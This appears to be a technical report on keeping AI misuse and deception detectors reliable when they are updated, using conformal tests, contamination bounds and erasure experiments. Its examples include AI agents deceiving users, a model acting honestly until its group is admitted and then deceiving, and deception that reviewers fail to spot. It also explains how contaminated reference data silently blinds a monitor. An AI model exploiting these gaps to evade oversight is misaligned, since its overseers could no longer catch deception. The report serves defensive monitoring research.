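If reviewers find nothing harmful among n inputs, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/n. Ruling out a share of 1% takes about 300 labels, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The size of the group hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

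Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. However, each subgroup needs its own sample. If the company had drawn 300 conversations from all 20,000, only about 22 would have been agent runs. Even if all 22 had been honest, up to 13% of the agent runs could have been deceptive.

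The acceptable share of contamination depends on what the operator is updating. In the earlier calculations, 1% contamination barely affected a refitted average, but it could disable a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign inputs. Updating the average might need 300 labels, while updating the threshold might need 3,000.

Even if a sample of 300 is clean, up to 1% of the 18,000 tax conversations, or 180, could be deceptive. Repeated sampling weakens the protection further. A group in which exactly 1% of conversations are harmful has a 5% chance of passing each time, so an operator who drew a fresh sample every week until the group passed would have about an even chance of admitting it within 14 weeks.

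Deliberately hidden cases are harder to rule out because the formula assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful input they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no adverse events. The bound doubles to 6/n, or 2% for 300 labels, if reviewers recognise only half of the deceptive answers, and their labels provide no bound if the model deceives them every time.

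A model could also behave honestly until the operator admits the group, then start deceiving users. The sample covers only the period it came from, so reviewers should keep sampling admitted groups.

### Conformal tests and contaminated references

A *conformal outlier test* shows clearly how a few missed anomalies can disable a threshold. It ranks a new input against the n scores in a reference:

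p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A low p means few reference examples look as unusual as the new input. A 1% test flags the input if p is at most 0.01. If the reference examples are clean and come from the same population as harmless new inputs, the test flags at most 1% of those harmless inputs on average.

The average is over all the references an operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that each operator has only one reference, and an unlucky one can cause too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. They offer a stricter version that stays within its false-alarm limits for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%, but may detect fewer anomalies.

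It is just as important that the inputs come from the same population. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's activations, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The researchers set these thresholds on only 200 curated prompts, so chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%. Most of the detectors exceeded that rate on real users' prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate close to 5%, but the detectors then caught some families of attack much better than others. An operator should therefore check each known kind of anomaly separately after an update.

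Now suppose that a reference of 1,000 examples contains ten high-scoring anomalies. Any new input that scores no higher than those ten has a p of at least

(1 + 10)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.011

A 1% test will never flag the anomaly, even if it scores higher than every benign example. With a clean reference, its p would be about 0.001. A larger reference doesn't help if the same share of it is contaminated, since 100 such anomalies among 10,000 examples also keep p just above 0.01.

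*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which tests whether language models have memorised particular texts, had a similar problem. Its reference set was 5,000 texts that were supposed to be newer than the model's training data, but twelve contained older text, and ten of those were among the highest scorers. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, five high-scoring texts are enough to block a detection. The researchers found ten of the twelve only by checking exhaustively with the help of AI agents.

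*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) explains why anomalies in the reference data usually go unnoticed. With 2,500 clean reference examples, a test with a 2% false-positive rate sets its threshold so that about 50 benign examples score above it. If 25 of those 50 are anomalies instead, the threshold is higher and the false-positive rate falls to about 1%. The operator sees fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement, but the detector also misses more anomalies.

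The false-positive rate can rise instead if the anomalies in the reference score lower than benign examples. If 100 of 1,000 reference examples are low-scoring anomalies, a 2% test still puts the threshold below the top 20 examples, but all 20 are benign, so the false-positive rate is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) adds that the limit on false alarms can fail if anomalies enter the data used to train the score. The separate store in the update procedure therefore has to keep anomalies out of the training data as well as the reference.

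### What fifty labels can restore

Bashari and colleagues developed Label-Trim, a method for cleaning a contaminated reference. People check the m highest-scoring examples and remove only the actual anomalies. The harmless examples stay because the test uses them to measure how high harmless inputs can score.

They tested it on images with references of 3,000 examples, a target false-positive rate of 1% and a budget of 50 labels. The table shows how many anomalies the test caught relative to the contaminated reference, averaged over six collections. For comparison, the last column shows the result of deleting the highest scorers without checking them.

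| Contamination share | Detections, Label-Trim | Detections, perfectly clean reference | False-positive rate, unchecked deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times | 1.7% |
| 3% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times | 3.6% |

Fifty labels were enough to recover all of the lost detections at 1% contamination and about four-fifths at 5%, where the reference contained 150 anomalies. The false-positive rate stayed at or below about 1%. Deleting examples without checking them also removed harmless ones, which set the threshold too low and caused up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as intended.

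The team also tried using the 50 labels to build a clean reference set of randomly chosen examples. With a target of 1%, this method detected nothing, because the lowest possible p-value with 50 reference examples is 1/51, or about 2%. A 1% test needs at least 99 reference examples.

Label-Trim finds only anomalies that the detector already scores highly. In a test on sensor records from the space shuttle, it removed a smaller share of the anomalies as contamination rose, because the training data were also contaminated, which made the detector worse at recognising anomalies. The proof that Label-Trim keeps false alarms close to the target rate α requires the budget m to be no more than α(n + 1), although larger budgets worked in practice.

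In the tax example, up to 180 deceptive conversations could remain in the group given the 300 random labels. Before using the group to set a 1% threshold, reviewers should also check its highest-scoring conversations, ideally using both detectors' scores. The new detector's highest scores determine the threshold, and the old detector's may reveal anomalies that the new one has learned to pass.

### An experiment that measures erasure

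Researchers can measure how many anomalies an update hides by adding known anomalies to the adaptation data:

1. They collect benign inputs from before and after a real change, such as a new model version, and two kinds of labelled anomaly, A and B.
2. They build adaptation sets of 10,000 inputs in which anomalies of kind A make up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10%.
3. They update a separate copy of the detector on each set and keep one copy frozen.
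4. For each copy, they choose the threshold that flags 1% of a separate set of new benign inputs.
5. They compare true-positive rates on anomalies of both kinds that no copy has learned from.

The copy updated on clean data shows the effect of the update alone, and any further drop in detection in the other copies comes from contamination. If the detector misses more anomalies of kind A but not of kind B, it has learned to accept kind A specifically. If it misses more of both, it has become worse at detecting anomalies in general.

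AUROC would be a poor substitute for the detection rate at the fixed false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 18.9% of the falsified runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%.

If an update changes only the threshold, all the copies rank inputs identically. Choosing a new threshold for each copy in step 4 would then undo the update, and the experiment would show no loss. For such updates, researchers should also report both error rates at the threshold the update set.

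They should also compare the detectors' decisions on each anomaly. Suppose the frozen detector and the updated one each catch 60 of 100 anomalies, but only 40 are the same. The true-positive rate hasn't changed, yet the update has erased 20 detections. Developers of image classifiers call such losses *negative flips*, a term used in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which divides their number by the number of all test cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts only cases that the old model got right. That version suits erasure better:

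erasure rate = (anomalies flagged before and passed after) / (anomalies flagged before)

In this example it is 20/60, or 33%.

### The closest existing results

No published study appears to have run this whole experiment on a language model's probes or dictionaries. Patra and Ben Taieb wrote in 2025 that test-time adaptation was largely unexplored in anomaly detection. Shire and Kim ran part of the experiment by contaminating the data they used to re-set and rescale their probes, but they did not retrain the probes on contaminated data.

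The closest match is *When Normality Shifts: Multi-Level WavLM Modeling for Open-World Audio Deepfake Detection* (Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues, 2026), which detects fake speech by measuring how far a recording's activations in a frozen speech network lie from those of genuine speech. (Huang's team used the same main title for a different paper.) Niekurzak's team then reset the threshold on unlabelled recordings, a known share of which were fake.

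One rule set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the new scores. The other used the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

threshold = median + z · 1.4826 · MAD

Here z is the distance between the median and the original threshold on clean data, in the same units. The table shows results on recordings that were not used to set the threshold.

| Share of fakes | True-positive rate, percentile | True-positive rate, median | False-positive rate, percentile | False-positive rate, median |
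|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% | 1.18% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 0.52% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% | 0.13% | 0.72% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% | 0.07% | 0.58% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% | 0.05% | 0.17% |

The frozen threshold caught 60.1% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 0.65%. With 5% contamination, the percentile rule lost more than two-thirds of those detections, while the median rule did slightly better than the frozen threshold. At 10% contamination, even the median rule did slightly worse than not updating.

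A second test, on recordings with new speech generators and audio compression, shows why the comparison needs a fixed false-positive rate. The frozen threshold caught 74.8% of the fakes but also flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings. Re-setting the threshold cut false alarms to about 1% and detection to about 1.5%. A threshold set on correctly labelled genuine speech did no better, so contamination did not erase these detections. The new conditions had damaged the detector's ranking of fake and genuine recordings, so no threshold could catch many fakes with so few false alarms.

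These results cover only threshold updates, and the fakes used for adaptation and testing came from the same pool. Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated the kinds when they contaminated a trusted set of images with backdoors, but they reported only AUROC. They also found that poor data quality can do more damage than contamination. Strong random noise in the trusted images reduced one version's AUROC from 99.7% to 71.7%, compared with 87.8% when 5% of the images contained the backdoor. An erasure experiment should therefore use adaptation data of equal quality in every condition.

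### Labels, delay and false alarms

In the tax example, reviewers label 600 random conversations. If they also check the 180 highest-scoring tax conversations, all 780 would take 65 hours at five minutes each, not counting the sample of inputs on which the detectors agree. Long agent runs could take much longer to judge than the log entries in OWAD's power-grid trial, which took an operator about nine seconds each.

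A statistical test might help reviewers decide where to start. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes tests of whether the share of outliers in a new batch exceeds a set limit. The tests worked well in simulations with as few as 20 trusted examples. But they would count examples of a harmless new topic as outliers, so they can't replace the labels.

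Until reviewers finish, the old detector keeps flagging about 18,000 tax conversations a week, nearly all of them harmless. The operator can move these flags to the end of the review queue but shouldn't discard them. Small groups take longer to review, because a group that produces 50 inputs a week takes six weeks to reach 300.

The rule also rejects some groups that are almost entirely harmless. If 0.1% of a group's inputs are harmful, the rule has a 26% chance of rejecting the group, because one harmful input among the 300 is enough for rejection. At 0.5%, the chance is 78%. The operator can remove the harmful inputs and label a larger sample, or accept continued false alarms on that group.

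If a drift alarm starts the procedure, its false alarms add work too. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared several drift monitors, each allowed 0.30 false alarms per stream. One of them, which counts low-confidence inputs, raised an alarm in all 90 runs on traffic without drift. Low-confidence inputs made up 6.1% of its calibration data and 7.3% of the live traffic.
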